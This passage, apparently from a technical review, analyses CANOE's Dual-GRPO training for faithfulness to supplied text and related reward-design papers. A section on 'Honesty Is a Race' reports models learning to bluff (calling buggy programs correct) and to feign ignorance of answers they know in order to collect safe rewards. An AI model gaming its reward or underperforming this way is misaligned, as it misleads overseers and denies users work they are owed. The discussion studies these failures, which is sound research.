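According to the abstract, CANOE outperforms "the most advanced LLMs, e.g., GPT-4o and OpenAI o1". Both were leading models in 2024 but no longer are. The trained 8-billion-parameter Llama's lead over GPT-4o comes mostly from the tests with altered passages. On the other five rows, GPT-4o is ahead, averaging 75.3 to the trained Llama's 72.1. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers, comes within 1.3 points of the trained Llama overall and within 0.1 points of the trained Qwen2.5 7B.

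A small model following altered passages much better than GPT-4o is still a notable result, and it supports the claim that this kind of faithfulness depends more on training than on size. Qwen2.5 without CANOE's training also supports this, since the 72-billion-parameter model is less accurate on ConFiQA (52.3%) than the 7-billion-parameter one (61.0%).

### How much of the exact-match gain is format

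The trained Llama's largest gain in exact match is on FiQA, where the score rises by 71.3 points, from 11.4 to 82.7. Accuracy on the same answers rises by only 25.6 points. Before training, 59.3% of the answers contained the stored answer, but most of those also contained other words. After training, almost every correct answer is the stored answer alone. Removing the extra words is useful if a program has to process the answers, but it doesn't make them more faithful to the text.

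*SanSi* (2026) reports the opposite change with a quite different reward. A model's exact-match score fell from 32.5 to 9.6 during training, while the share of its answers that a grader marked correct barely changed, from 37.0% to 37.5%. The model's average answer had grown from 2.6 to 5.5 words. Exact match can evidently move by more than 20 points in either direction without much change in how many questions a model answers correctly.

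The low starting scores on FiQA are puzzling, and Si and colleagues don't explain them. The untrained Llama has an exact match of 49.2 on ConFiQA but 11.4 on FiQA, although the two sets share their questions and the paper describes only one prompt for short answers. The untrained Qwen2.5 14B scores 34.1 and 0.8. It finds the right answer in 61.4% of the FiQA passages but almost never states it in the expected form, which suggests that the stored answers don't match the way models normally write them.

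FiQA accounts for 39% of the Llama model's gain in average exact match and 43% of Qwen2.5 7B's. Together, FiQA and ConFiQA, the two tests that share their relations with the training data, account for more than half of the gain for both models. Without these two tests, the Llama model's average gain on the remaining six scores is 14.2 points by exact match and 13.6 by accuracy, and Qwen2.5 7B's is 12.0 and 11.5. These figures are probably a better guide to how much the training helps on unfamiliar material than the headline gains of 22.6 and 19.0 points.

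### Different prompts for trained and untrained models

The test prompts also differed. Si and colleagues gave the CANOE models the training prompt, which calls for reasoning based on the passage, then a long answer and a short one. They gave the other models a plain prompt to refer to the passages and answer "with just a few words". The comparison therefore combines the effect of training with the effect of the prompt. Testing the untrained models with CANOE's prompt would separate the two, but Si and colleagues do not report those results.

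Reasoning before answering should help most when a question requires several steps. On ConFiQA, the trained Llama's accuracy rises by 13.0 points on questions about a single fact, by 24.2 on chains of facts with one altered, and by 30.7 on chains with every fact altered. CANOE's training data could also explain this pattern, because much of it consists of such chains.

Si and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, which gives a rough idea of how much reasoning can help without new training. Turning it on raised accuracy on FaithEval from 45.6% to 57.0%, but on ConFiQA only from 36.0% to 38.7%, and the average over all tests rose by 3.3 points. If the effect on Llama 3 8B were similar, the prompt would account for a modest part of the gain. But a small model might react differently, and the CANOE prompt changes more than whether the model reasons.

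*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), a later paper that introduces a rival method called ProbeRAG and compares it with CANOE, suggests that prompts have a larger effect. On ConFiQA's chains of false facts, a specialised prompt raised the exact match of Llama 3.1 8B without further training from 22.5 to 57.3, while CANOE reached 74.2. But on FaithEval, the same prompt lowered the model's exact match from 53.1 to 15.1.

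These experiments are also a partial check on CANOE by other researchers. With Llama 3.1 8B, CANOE raised exact match by 28.7 to 51.7 points on the three parts of ConFiQA, but by only 3.2 points on FaithEval and 3.7 on SQuAD, whose passages are true. This fits the suspicion that CANOE helps most with questions like those in its training data. With Qwen3 8B, however, exact match on FaithEval rose from 23.8 to 60.2. F1, a measure of word overlap that gives partial credit, rose less, from 55.5 to 70.3, so part of the gain in exact match again comes from the format of the answers. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* misdescribes CANOE as a form of DPO that depends on preference data, which leaves some doubt about how closely its version follows the original.

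### Long answers

The improvement on long tasks is the most important result for Dual-GRPO, because the training questions have no long reference answers. Llama 3 8B's share of fully supported answers rose from 64.2% to 74.4% on XSum, from 77.1% to 84.4% on WikiLarge and from 58.5% to 64.9% on CLAPNQ. Qwen2.5 7B gained 9.0, 28.3 and 4.0 points on the same tasks. GPT-4o still scored higher than the trained Llama on all three, by 6.3, 3.7 and 5.4 points. Qwen2.5 14B with CANOE beat GPT-4o only on WikiLarge.

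Some of the comparison scores look unreliable. MiniCheck classified only 20.2% of the untrained Qwen2.5 32B's summaries as fully supported, against 68.2% for the 14B model and 71.2% for the 72B model. But GPT-4o gave the 32B model's summaries a quality score of 90.3, close to the scores of the other two models. One unsupported statement fails a whole answer, so a habit such as adding a closing remark could explain the low MiniCheck score. If so, training could improve this score partly by removing such habits. That would still make the model more faithful by the strict definition, but it would be less interesting than making the model read the text more carefully.

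The MiniCheck scores also don't rule out the copying that the length reward was meant to prevent, but the few examples that Si and colleagues print are reassuring. When asked to summarize an article about comedy clubs, the trained Llama condensed it into a paragraph that connects its topics in flowing prose.

Another example in the CANOE paper shows why unsupported additions are hard to judge. Asked what Greeks say when they break plates, the untrained Qwen2.5 7B replied that the passages did not mention it, which the paper marks as wrong. The trained model cited a television episode in which a character breaks plates and exclaims "Opa!", and inferred that Greeks might say this. It added that the word often expresses joy, excitement or approval, and the paper marks this explanation as correct too. However, the paper does not print the passages, and a model could easily have supplied the explanation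 from memory.

The ratings GPT-4o gave for readability and coherence, which Si and colleagues report as percentages, also improved. The Llama model gained 15.4 points on average, with its largest gain on CLAPNQ, from 39.2 to 65.5. The average for Qwen2.5 7B rose from 74.3 to 82.3. GPT-4o gave its own answers the highest average, 92.4. These ratings are little evidence of faithfulness. For CLAPNQ, the rating prompt contains the question and the answer but not the passage, so GPT-4o could not tell whether a detail in the answer was missing from the passage.

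GPT-4o may also be an unreliable judge of long answers. On *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test of models that score long texts, the August 2024 version scored 41.1 overall, 14.2 on question answering and 25.1 on answers from retrieved passages. Si and colleagues used the November 2024 version. A judge that scores poorly on this test may still tell a coherent paragraph from a fragment, so the large differences in quality are more credible than the small ones.

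In a small human evaluation, three PhD students compared long answers from Llama 3 8B before and after training, on 30 samples from each of the three tasks. They chose a winner or declared a tie for readability, faithfulness, helpfulness and naturalness. The majority decided, and when there was no majority, the students discussed the case and voted again. Si and colleagues conclude that CANOE reduces unfaithful statements while preserving quality.

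A result near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 90 samples, and about 18 points for a single task with 30 samples. The paper doesn't report how often the students agreed or whether they knew which model had written each answer. The students compared CANOE only with the untrained model, so their votes don't show whether CANOE is better than other training methods.

Si and colleagues also scored the long answers on the short-answer tests. The trained Llama's long answers scored higher than its short ones on every test, with 92.3% against 80.9% on ConFiQA and 74.1% against 65.1% on average. They therefore recommend showing users the long answer. But a longer text is more likely to contain the stored words, and the rest of the text doesn't affect the score. In training, the model succeeded less often when it had to extract the answer from its own long text (66.1%) than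 when it had the passage (70.3%).

### Fine-tuning on the same questions

To test whether the data alone could explain the improvement, Si and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to imitate the 10,000 short answers instead of using reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned Llama improved by 12.1 points on ConFiQA and 20.5 on CNQ, but got worse on FaithEval and all three long tasks. Its average accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.4%. Fine-tuning taught it to handle questions much like those in the data but did not make it more faithful in general.

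The sharpest decline was on the search-based sets, where the Llama model's accuracy dropped from 44.8% to 21.0%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it fell from 18.2% to 5.4%, and on TriviaQA from 60.2% to 26.3%. (Si and colleagues report an exact-match score of 26.6 for TriviaQA, higher than the accuracy. This is impossible if both figures count the same answers, since an exact match always contains the stored answer.) Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell much less, from 45.3% to 41.7% over the four sets.

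Unlike the other sets, the search-based sets can reward a model for remembering an answer that the retrieved passages lack, even though such an answer is unfaithful. Fine-tuning may have made the model less likely to answer from memory by teaching it always to take a name from the text. It may also have made the model worse at finding answers in long, noisy passages, because it practised so much on short, tidy ones. The scores cannot distinguish these explanations. Because remembered answers can raise scores on these sets, CANOE's gain of 6.9 points on them is weaker evidence of faithfulness than its gains elsewhere.

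The comparison favours reinforcement learning but doesn't isolate its effect, because the fine-tuned models were trained to produce only short answers, while the CANOE models were also trained to produce reasoning and long answers. A fairer comparison would use a model fine-tuned on outputs with all three parts, for example outputs that had earned the full reward.

CANOE's gains extend to other languages and longer texts. On three Chinese tests judged by GPT-4o, the trained Llama improved from 80.1 to 88.2 on questions about one document, from 65.2 to 75.3 on questions about several, and from 42.2 to 65.2 on summaries of meetings. Si and colleagues can fairly call this transfer, because CANOE's data is in English and its passages are short.

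### Memory, confidence and unanswerable questions

Half of the training passages are false, so training might have taught the model false facts. To check, Si and colleagues gave the models FaithEval's science questions without any passage. The trained models answered about as well as the untrained ones, which suggests that CANOE changes when a model uses its stored knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. But these are multiple-choice questions about school science, while the false passages concern famous people, places and works. Si and colleagues don't report a more direct test, such as asking the model where Super Mario comes from after training has rewarded it for answering "South Korea".

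Si and colleagues also claim that CANOE reduces overconfidence. For each model, they took the ten unfaithful answers with the highest perplexity from each of the 11 tests. Perplexity is high when a model assigns its own text a low probability. The CANOE models had high perplexity on these answers, which Si and colleagues interpret as low confidence in false statements. However, this selection leaves out the answers that matter most for overconfidence, the wrong ones a model gives with confidence.

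None of the 11 tests measures whether a model indicates when a passage lacks the answer. In the search-based tests, a reply of "I don't know" counts as wrong even if the passages contain no answer.

The omission matters because training only on answerable questions can make models answer everything. Zhang, Peng and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B on different proportions of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before training, the two Llama models answered 48.7% and 22.7% of the unanswerable test questions. After training on answerable questions alone, both answered all of them. All three models were best at switching between answering and abstaining when about half the training questions were answerable.

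Their reward gave −1 to "I don't know" on an answerable question and 0 to a wrong answer, so it pushed models towards guessing. CANOE's accuracy reward gives 0 to both, so it pushes less hard. It still favours guessing, because all of its questions are supposed to be answerable and saying "I don't know" never earns the reward, even when a guess might. Before CANOE training, Si and colleagues' Qwen2.5 7B told its user that the passages did not mention what Greeks say. CANOE gives a model no reason to keep giving such replies when they are correct.

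## What happened when only the short answer was rewarded

Si and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on the same 10,000 questions with ordinary GRPO, the simpler method that Dual-GRPO replaced. The prompt asked for reasoning and then a single "concise response", and the reward depended on whether that response matched the stored answer.

The model became much better at short answers and almost stopped writing long ones. The SFT averages in the table come from the scores Si and colleagues report for each test. All figures are percentages.

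| Llama 3 8B | Short answers: exact match | Short answers: accuracy | Long answers: fully supported | Long answers: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.3 | 51.9 | 66.6 | 64.3 |
| SFT on the short answers | 43.2 | 52.0 | 63.9 | not reported |
| GRPO, short answer only | 60.5 | 66.6 | withheld | 23.5 |
| Dual-GRPO | 67.7 | 73.1 | 74.6 | 79.7 |

Ordinary GRPO accounts for 24.2 of the 31.4 points that CANOE gains in exact match, so most of the improvement on short answers needs no long answer at all. The run also gives a fairer comparison between reinforcement learning and imitation than CANOE itself does. Both the SFT model and this one learned only from short answers, and the GRPO model is 14.6 points more accurate. (It also reasons before it answers, which may explain part of the gap.)

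The quality score of 23.5 is probably close to the lowest possible. GPT-4o rates each long answer from 1 to 5, and Si and colleagues report the ratings as percentages without explaining the conversion. If they divide the rating by five, the lowest possible score is 20, and 23.5 means an average rating of about 1.2. In that case, GPT-4o gave the lowest rating to a large majority of the answers.

### Three replies

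The instruction for one news article was to "provide a summary as the response", and the model replied "Comedy clubs". For a passage about dance, the question was "What is the type and definition of this dance?" The model replied "Ballet", which gives the type but not the definition.

In the third example, the model was asked to simplify a short passage about the first Pokémon games, and it replied "Pocket Monsters Red and Green". Si and colleagues describe the model as copying spans of text, but the passage they print has "Pokémon Red and Green". "Pocket Monsters" is the series' name in Japan, so the model seems to have taken it from memory. If the printed passage is complete, the reply isn't even faithful in the strict sense.

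CANOE's reply to the same passage is a complete sentence, and the paper marks it as correct. But the reply describes Red and Green as "later enhanced and reprogrammed for international release". According to the passage, the developers reprogrammed a separate blue version.

### Why a bare name earns the most

The stored answer to the earlier question about Super Mario's country of origin is "Japan". The model makes seven attempts, as in CANOE's training. Suppose three are "Japan", two are "Super Mario originated from Japan." and two are "Kyoto". Exact match gives a reward of 1 to each "Japan" and 0 to the other four attempts. The mean reward is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each "Japan" gets an advantage of +1.15 and each of the others gets −0.87.

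The faithful sentence therefore gets the same negative advantage as the wrong city. The update makes the model less likely to name Kyoto, but also less likely to write a sentence. Over thousands of questions, the wrong answers vary while sentences are always penalized, so training consistently pushes the model to write a name and stop.

Copying is the easiest way to get the name right, since the passage usually contains it and a reworded name may fail the exact-match check. Copying also works as well on false passages as on true ones, whereas answering from memory fails on the false ones. The model still has to pick the right name, so it learns a real reading skill, but the reward trains that skill for only one form of answer.

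A summary task has no stored name to find, so a model that has learned to pick out the most relevant phrase and stop would probably give the topic of the text. Both "Comedy clubs" and "Ballet" fit this explanation.

### Why the habit reached other instructions

All 10,000 training questions ask for a short answer. The model is never penalized for answering in a fragment, so the reward doesn't teach it when fragments are appropriate. The same parameters produce short answers and summaries, so an update that makes the model stop early on one kind of prompt can make it stop early on others.

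*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect within a single training set. Questions that a model always answers correctly give GRPO no learning signal, but the model's answers to them can still change, because updates from other questions alter the same parameters. The model then fails some problems it had previously solved. Bringing such questions back into training before the forgetting built up reduced it. CANOE could not do this for summaries, because its data contains none.

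Narrow training does not always have this effect. *VerIF* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on following instructions left general performance intact, and even improved it on some tests of conversation and mathematics. Its proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens patterns a model already has, whereas SFT is more likely to make a model forget. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) also cites evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. If that explanation holds for the GRPO model, the model may still be able to write a summary, even though it tends not to. Si and colleagues write that such models "lose their ability to generate long-form responses", but we can't tell from a few terse replies whether a model has lost the ability or just stopped using it.

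### What the drift penalty can and cannot do

GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model apparently did not prevent this. The penalty's weight $\beta$ was presumably 0.04, as in CANOE's training, since the paper gives only one value.

A penalty of that size is weak compared with the reward. In a simplified version of the objective, without clipping and without dividing by the group's standard deviation, the best possible model $\pi^*$ gives an answer $o$ to a question $q$ with a probability proportional to

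$$\pi_{ref}(o|q)\, e^{r(o)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{ref}$ is the starting model and $r(o)$ is the reward. Training thus multiplies the odds of an answer with reward 1 over an answer with reward 0 by $e^{1/\beta}$. For $\beta = 0.04$ this is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. If the starting model wrote a million full sentences for every bare name, the optimum would still be about 72,000 bare names for every full sentence. Two passes over the data at a low learning rate stop well short of this optimum, but they move the model towards it.

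The penalty matters more when two answers earn the same reward, because it then favours the one that the starting model was more likely to give. It also slows the model's overall change. However, GRPO computes the penalty only on answers to the training questions, which include no summary requests, so it doesn't increase if the model starts answering those requests with two words.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to relying on the drift penalty in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, and they tested mixing in general data instead, on models that process images as well as text. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on reasoning problems lowered its score for outlining objects in pictures from 65.1 to 57.6. When they mixed in general data in equal shares, the score was 65.2. Adding a drift penalty to the mixture left that score at 65.1 and lowered the score on a hard reasoning test from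 31.9 to 29.6. They did not test the penalty without the mixed data, so its effect alone is unknown. The added data included locating objects in pictures, which is close to the skill that had declined.

### Why a faithfulness score needs a companion

Si and colleagues do not report the GRPO model's faithfulness score on long tasks because the model answers in fragments, which make the score meaningless. An answer like "Comedy clubs" contains no claim that could be unsupported, so it counts as faithful by default. A model that always answered this way could score higher than GPT-4o.

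Withholding the score was right, but this is only possible when the failure is obvious. A model that reduced every summary to one safe sentence would also improve its faithfulness score, and nobody would think to withhold that score. Evaluations of faithfulness therefore need to also measure whether the answer followed the instruction.

The quality rating only partly fills this role because it reflects readability and coherence, not how much of the source the answer covers. GPT-4o still gave very low marks to two-word replies, but a single clear sentence could do well on both criteria. The paper also gives no quality ratings for the competing methods, Context-DPO and SCOPE, or for the SFT model, so their faithfulness scores on long tasks could reflect more careful answers or merely shorter ones.

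A count of claims is a more direct check. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, score a long answer as correct if all its claims are correct, so a refusal that makes no claims also counts as correct. They therefore also report the average number of claims per answer, which fell when they trained their own model. A count can't show whether the claims are the important ones, and testing that requires a list of points the answer should contain.

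### Which change prevents the collapse?

Si and colleagues attribute the better long answers to Dual-GRPO, which adds a separate place for a long answer, a request for complete sentences there, and the proxy reward. Any of these changes could have kept the model writing sentences.

The prompts at test time may also have differed. Si and colleagues tested CANOE with its training prompt, but they don't state which prompt the GRPO model received. If the GRPO model also received its training prompt, it was told to be concise even when the task was to write a summary. "Comedy clubs" would still be a poor response, but the model would have been brief partly because it was following instructions.

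The SFT model gives some reason to think the prompt was responsible. It was also trained only on short answers, yet its share of fully supported long answers stayed close to the untrained model's, and Si and colleagues did report that figure. It was presumably still writing whole sentences. Like the other comparison models, it received ordinary prompts that asked for a summary but not a brief one. However, reinforcement learning may have changed the model's behavior more than SFT did.

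Four further runs would help to separate these explanations.

| Run | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Untrained model with the "concise response" prompt | How much the prompt shortens summaries without any training |
| GRPO model with an ordinary request for a long summary | Whether the model can still write one |
| Two answers, but no proxy reward | Whether a separate place for the long answer is enough |
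| Short answers only, mixed with ordinary instructions | Whether the lack of variety in the training data is to blame |

The run without the proxy reward would be the most informative about Dual-GRPO, and there are reasons to expect it to avoid most of the collapse. The model could satisfy exact match with its short answer, so writing the long answer in full sentences would no longer lower its reward. The proxy reward does little to encourage full sentences, since the single word "Japan" would probably earn it, but it may still improve the content of the long answers.

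*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) offers related evidence from a puzzle about number sequences. When the reward depended only on the answer, the model's responses quickly became shorter. Adding a reward for the format kept them about as long as before training, although both versions ended up similarly accurate. With the format reward, nearly every response contained Python code, but the model did not work through the code to reach its answer. If an answer stays long without the proxy reward, the extra text might likewise be filler.

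Mixing in ordinary instructions would test a different remedy while leaving the short-answer reward unchanged. No simple rule can score a summary, but Phan and colleagues avoided this problem by combining reinforcement learning on some tasks with supervised training on others. A version of CANOE could similarly combine supervised training on good summaries with reinforcement learning on short answers, although a person or another model would have to write the summaries.

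Dual-GRPO may also confine the habit to the short answer rather than remove it. On long tasks, Si and colleagues grade only the text that CANOE marks as its long answer. When asked to summarise the article about comedy clubs, CANOE might well have given "Comedy clubs" as its short answer too. This wouldn't matter to a user who sees only the long answer, but it would mean the model needs the two-part prompt to keep behaving well.

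Dual-GRPO, which asks for both a long and a short answer, beats ordinary GRPO on the short answers by 7.2 points in exact match and 6.5 in accuracy. Since the model writes its long answer first, that answer may serve as extra reasoning for the short one. The proxy reward could also be responsible, and the run without it would help settle this too.

### Long answers on short-answer tests

On the short-answer tests, CANOE's long answers scored higher than its short ones by an average of 9.0 points for the Llama model, 6.9 for Qwen2.5 7B and a little over 4 for Qwen2.5 14B. So for at least 9% of the questions, the Llama model wrote the stored answer in its long text and then gave a short answer that didn't contain it.

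Some of these short answers may have been right but worded differently from the stored answer. For example, "United States" fails if the stored answer is "United States of America". A long answer can include a full name, a nickname and a date, and it passes if any of them matches.

A long answer can also name more than one candidate. If the altered passage gives South Korea as Super Mario's country of origin, a long answer could read "The passage names South Korea, although the series comes from Japan." This counts as correct because it contains the stored answer, but the second half comes from memory and contradicts the passage, whereas the short answer can name only one country. The gap was smallest for the Llama model on FaithEval (3.6 points), where the model chooses from a fixed list of options, and largest on Natural Questions (12.4 points), where answers are open-ended.

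Bi and colleagues use a stricter rule for ConFiQA that rejects any answer that mentions the original fact, so it would reject the sentence about South Korea and Japan. Applying this rule to both kinds of answer would show how much of the 11.4-point gap on ConFiQA comes from long answers that mention both facts. Comparing them with the untrained model's answers would also help, but that model wrote no long answers to these questions.

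## Separate rewards for short and long answers: the MiMo and Qwen3 experiments

CANOE's proxy reward doesn't penalise invented remarks in a long answer. Catching them requires checking every statement, which no fixed rule can do. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA*, by Wang and colleagues at Peking University and the electronics company Xiaomi, therefore uses two separate rewards. A rule scores short answers, and an LLM judge splits long answers into claims and checks each one. The team used GRPO to train two small reasoning models, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

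### A small reward for declining

The rule for short answers gives 1 for an exact match with the stored answer, 0.1 for "I don't know", 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a reply in which the software can't find an answer.

Under CANOE's accuracy reward, guessing never lowers the expected reward. With a reward of 0.1 for declining, it can. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns $p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$ on average, so declining has the higher expected reward only when $p$ is below 10%. A model that maximised this reward would still guess at a question it expected to get wrong five times out of six.

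The short training questions come from TriviaQA and from sets of mathematics problems, a quarter of which have no solution. The table compares the models before and after training, using the version in which the model also summarises its reasoning for the judge to check. All figures are percentages except the number of claims per answer.

| | MiMo-7B before | MiMo-7B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
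|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: right | 36.5 | 45.9 | 33.7 | 45.4 |
| TriviaQA: wrong | 61.5 | 27.9 | 65.9 | 28.9 |
| SimpleQA: right | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| SimpleQA: wrong | 51.1 | 14.2 | 70.6 | 13.0 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 49.2 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 47.5 |
| FACTS Grounding: fully supported answers | 35.0 | 79.4 | 47.1 | 79.4 |
| FACTS Grounding: supported claims | 85.2 | 94.0 | 83.6 | 93.1 |
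| FACTS Grounding: claims per answer | 14.2 | 5.4 | 8.5 | 4.2 |

On TriviaQA, which the models answered from memory, MiMo's error rate fell by 33.6 points but its accuracy rose by only 9.4, so most of the former errors presumably became refusals. The refusals also came first, as the error rate dropped within about the first 40 of the 140 training steps and accuracy began to climb steadily only after that.

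The results on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that are very hard for both models, fit the 10% threshold well. Before training, fewer than 4% of each model's answers were right. After training, the models attempted only about 15% of the questions and got 12% to 13% of those right. On questions this hard, a model that declined whenever its chance of being right was below 10% would get slightly more than 10% of its attempted answers right.

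The models also became much better at declining mathematics problems that have no solution. MiMo's score on these rose from 40.6% to 84.4% and Qwen3's from 5.5% to 74.2%. However, this ability depended on the prompt. In another run, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer, but the test prompts did not. The model then declined none of the unanswerable questions. Wang and colleagues recommend always including the instruction.

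MiMo improved on both years of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, perhaps because the training data includes solvable problems. Qwen3 lost 2.5 points on the 2025 problems, which is less than one problem out of 30. Another version of Qwen3, trained without a check on its reasoning, lost 7.5 and 6.7 points on the two years. Wang and colleagues suspect that their data was worse than the data Alibaba had used.

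### When rewards teach bluffing or false ignorance

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a more general form of this choice. Suppose one reply always earns $b$, while another earns $r$ if a checker accepts it, which happens with probability $p$. In the simplest case, GRPO pushes the model towards the checked reply when $pr > b$ and towards the safe one when $pr < b$. With Wang and colleagues' values, $b = 0.1$ and $r = 1$, the threshold for $p$ is again 10%.

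Their main examples concern bluffing, where a model collects the safe reward by giving a verdict that nobody can check. They asked a 3-billion-parameter model whether programs contained bugs. If it answered "buggy", it had to supply an input that made the program fail, which software could test. The answer "correct" earned $b$ whether or not it was true. Before this training, the model caught 66% of the buggy programs. After 20 steps with $pr/b$ at 0.95, it called every program correct.

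With a ratio of 1.25, the share of bugs caught fell to 0 before recovering to 39%, even though that ratio should have favoured honesty. The model learned to answer "correct" on programs without bugs, where that is the right verdict, and this carried over to the buggy ones. Raising the ratio to 3 led the model to catch 93% of the bugs but accept only 45% of the correct programs, down from 80%.

Rewarding refusals makes declining the safe reply, so the model may claim not to know answers it does know. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was right 70.1% of the time. A right answer earned a reward of 1, declining earned 0 and a wrong answer earned $-\lambda$. Declining has the higher expected reward when the probability $p$ of answering correctly is below $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. At this model's average accuracy, the two choices have equal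 expected reward when $\lambda = 2.34$.

With a quarter of the break-even penalty, the trained model declined 1% to 3% of the test problems. With four times the break-even penalty, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. It had mostly learned to treat all questions alike instead of judging each one. With 1.25 times the break-even penalty, it still answered 94% of the problems, because its accuracy rose enough during training to make answering worthwhile again.

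A threshold calculated in advance is therefore only a guide to what a model will learn. Bottman and Oblomkov also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would move the threshold. Wang and colleagues' models did distinguish between easier and harder questions, attempting about three quarters of the TriviaQA questions but few of those in SimpleQA. In work with supplied texts, the equivalent of false ignorance would be saying that a passage lacks an answer when it contains one.

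### Long answers: every claim needs support

For long answers, Wang and colleagues use the reward

$$R = f_{claim} - 0.2\,p_{format} - 0.2\,p_{density}$$

Here $f_{claim}$ is 1 if the judge finds support for every claim and 0 otherwise. The format penalty $p_{format}$ is 1 for faults such as garbled or repeated text. The density penalty $p_{density}$ is 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for an answer with some additional information and 1 for a bare answer. A fully supported answer thus earns 1 if it is rich and 0.8 if it is bare, while a rich answer with one unsupported claim earns 0.

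The judge is GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It is prompted to check the answer sentence by sentence, quote a passage that proves each supported sentence, and treat a sentence as unsupported if it finds no clear proof. It must not use its own knowledge, so an answer fails if it includes a true statement that the text doesn't contain. This test closely matches the definition of contextual faithfulness. It requires no human preference labels, but the score depends on a language model's judgment.

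The documents are much longer than CANOE's passages. Wang and colleagues took 2,000 web texts of 32,000 to 80,000 characters and had a language model write a question about each, such as a request to summarise it or to explain the reasons behind a decision. They didn't alter the texts to contain false facts.

A second set of long questions has no supplied text. For example, a TriviaQA question about who won the 2008 Wimbledon men's final becomes a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain his nickname. Only the judge sees the documents, so this set trains factuality.

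On FACTS Grounding, which tests long answers based on supplied documents, both models ended with 79.4% of their answers fully supported. GPT-OSS-120B was also the judge in this test, so the models may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. LongFact, which asks for detailed answers without a document, used a different judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. MiMo's share of fully correct answers on LongFact rose from 32.0% to 51.5% and Qwen3's from 38.0% to 73.0%, so the training did more than teach the models to satisfy GPT-OSS-120B.

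### What the shorter answers left out

MiMo's answers on FACTS Grounding contained less than half as many claims after training. Based on the claim count and the share of supported claims, an average answer had about 12.1 supported and 2.1 unsupported claims before training, and about 5.1 and 0.3 afterwards. MiMo therefore dropped about four supported claims for each unsupported one. Some of these supported claims may have been unimportant, but the results don't show how many.

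The reward explains much of this. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 14 claims is fully supported 49% of the time and an answer with five claims 77% of the time. Even with the full density penalty, the shorter answer receives an average reward of 0.57, compared with 0.49 for the longer one. The penalty is too small to offset the risk that each additional claim adds.

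Refusals make the scores harder to interpret because an answer with no claims counts as correct. On a test that asks for biographies from memory, Qwen3's score rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but Wang and colleagues found that their trained Qwen3 models declined about 30% of the requests. If all of these refusals counted as correct, they made up roughly two thirds of the score. MiMo declined about 20%, and the better of its two trained versions scored only 21.2%.

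The same problem probably affects the training reward. The judge's prompt has a label for sentences that need no support, and "I don't know" would fit it. A refusal would then earn 0.8 even with the full density penalty, eight times as much as refusing a short question. Refusing would earn more on average than a rich answer whenever the chance of full support was below 80%. The judge must also record whether the answer fulfils the request, but the published formula doesn't use this. A simple fix would be to reward only answers that fulfil the request.

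### Three attempts to keep the detail

Wang and colleagues tried three ways to stop the answers from shrinking. The first, the density penalty, was part of the training behind the main results and did not prevent the decline from 14.2 to 5.4 claims.

The second gave a reward when a judge found the new answer more informative than one from the untrained model. It didn't meaningfully raise the number of claims. The judge was supposed to ignore accuracy, but Wang and colleagues suspect that it kept preferring the shorter answers because the untrained model's long ones contained so many errors.

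The third remedy rewarded the number of claims relative to the untrained model's answer. This produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy of the three methods on all three long-answer tests. The count included unsupported claims, so the model could raise the count by making things up.

### Rewarding the share of supported claims

An alternative is to give partial credit. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, base their reward on VeriScore, a method that splits an answer into claims and checks each against web search results. If $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number with support, the reward is

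$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{better than the reference answer}\}$$

The first term rewards precision, and the second rewards detail. The third is meant to keep answers relevant, and uses a language model to compare the answer with one from a reference model. The model being trained answers from memory, so these experiments concern factuality. The same reward could train a model to be faithful to a supplied text if the judge checked claims against that text instead.

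Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of the terms. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward terms | Claims with support (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
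| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |

The second version looks best on both measures of factuality, but it did worst when GPT-4o judged the answers. The model had added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when a model was asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law.

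Partial credit encourages padding. If five out of ten claims have support, the precision term is 5/11, or 0.45. Adding ten supported but irrelevant claims raises it to 15/21, or 0.71. Wang and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward encourages short answers, because padding can't make up for an error and each further claim risks adding one. The relevance term reduced the padding but lowered precision by 1.6 points.

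### Binary RAR: rewarding answers without contradictions

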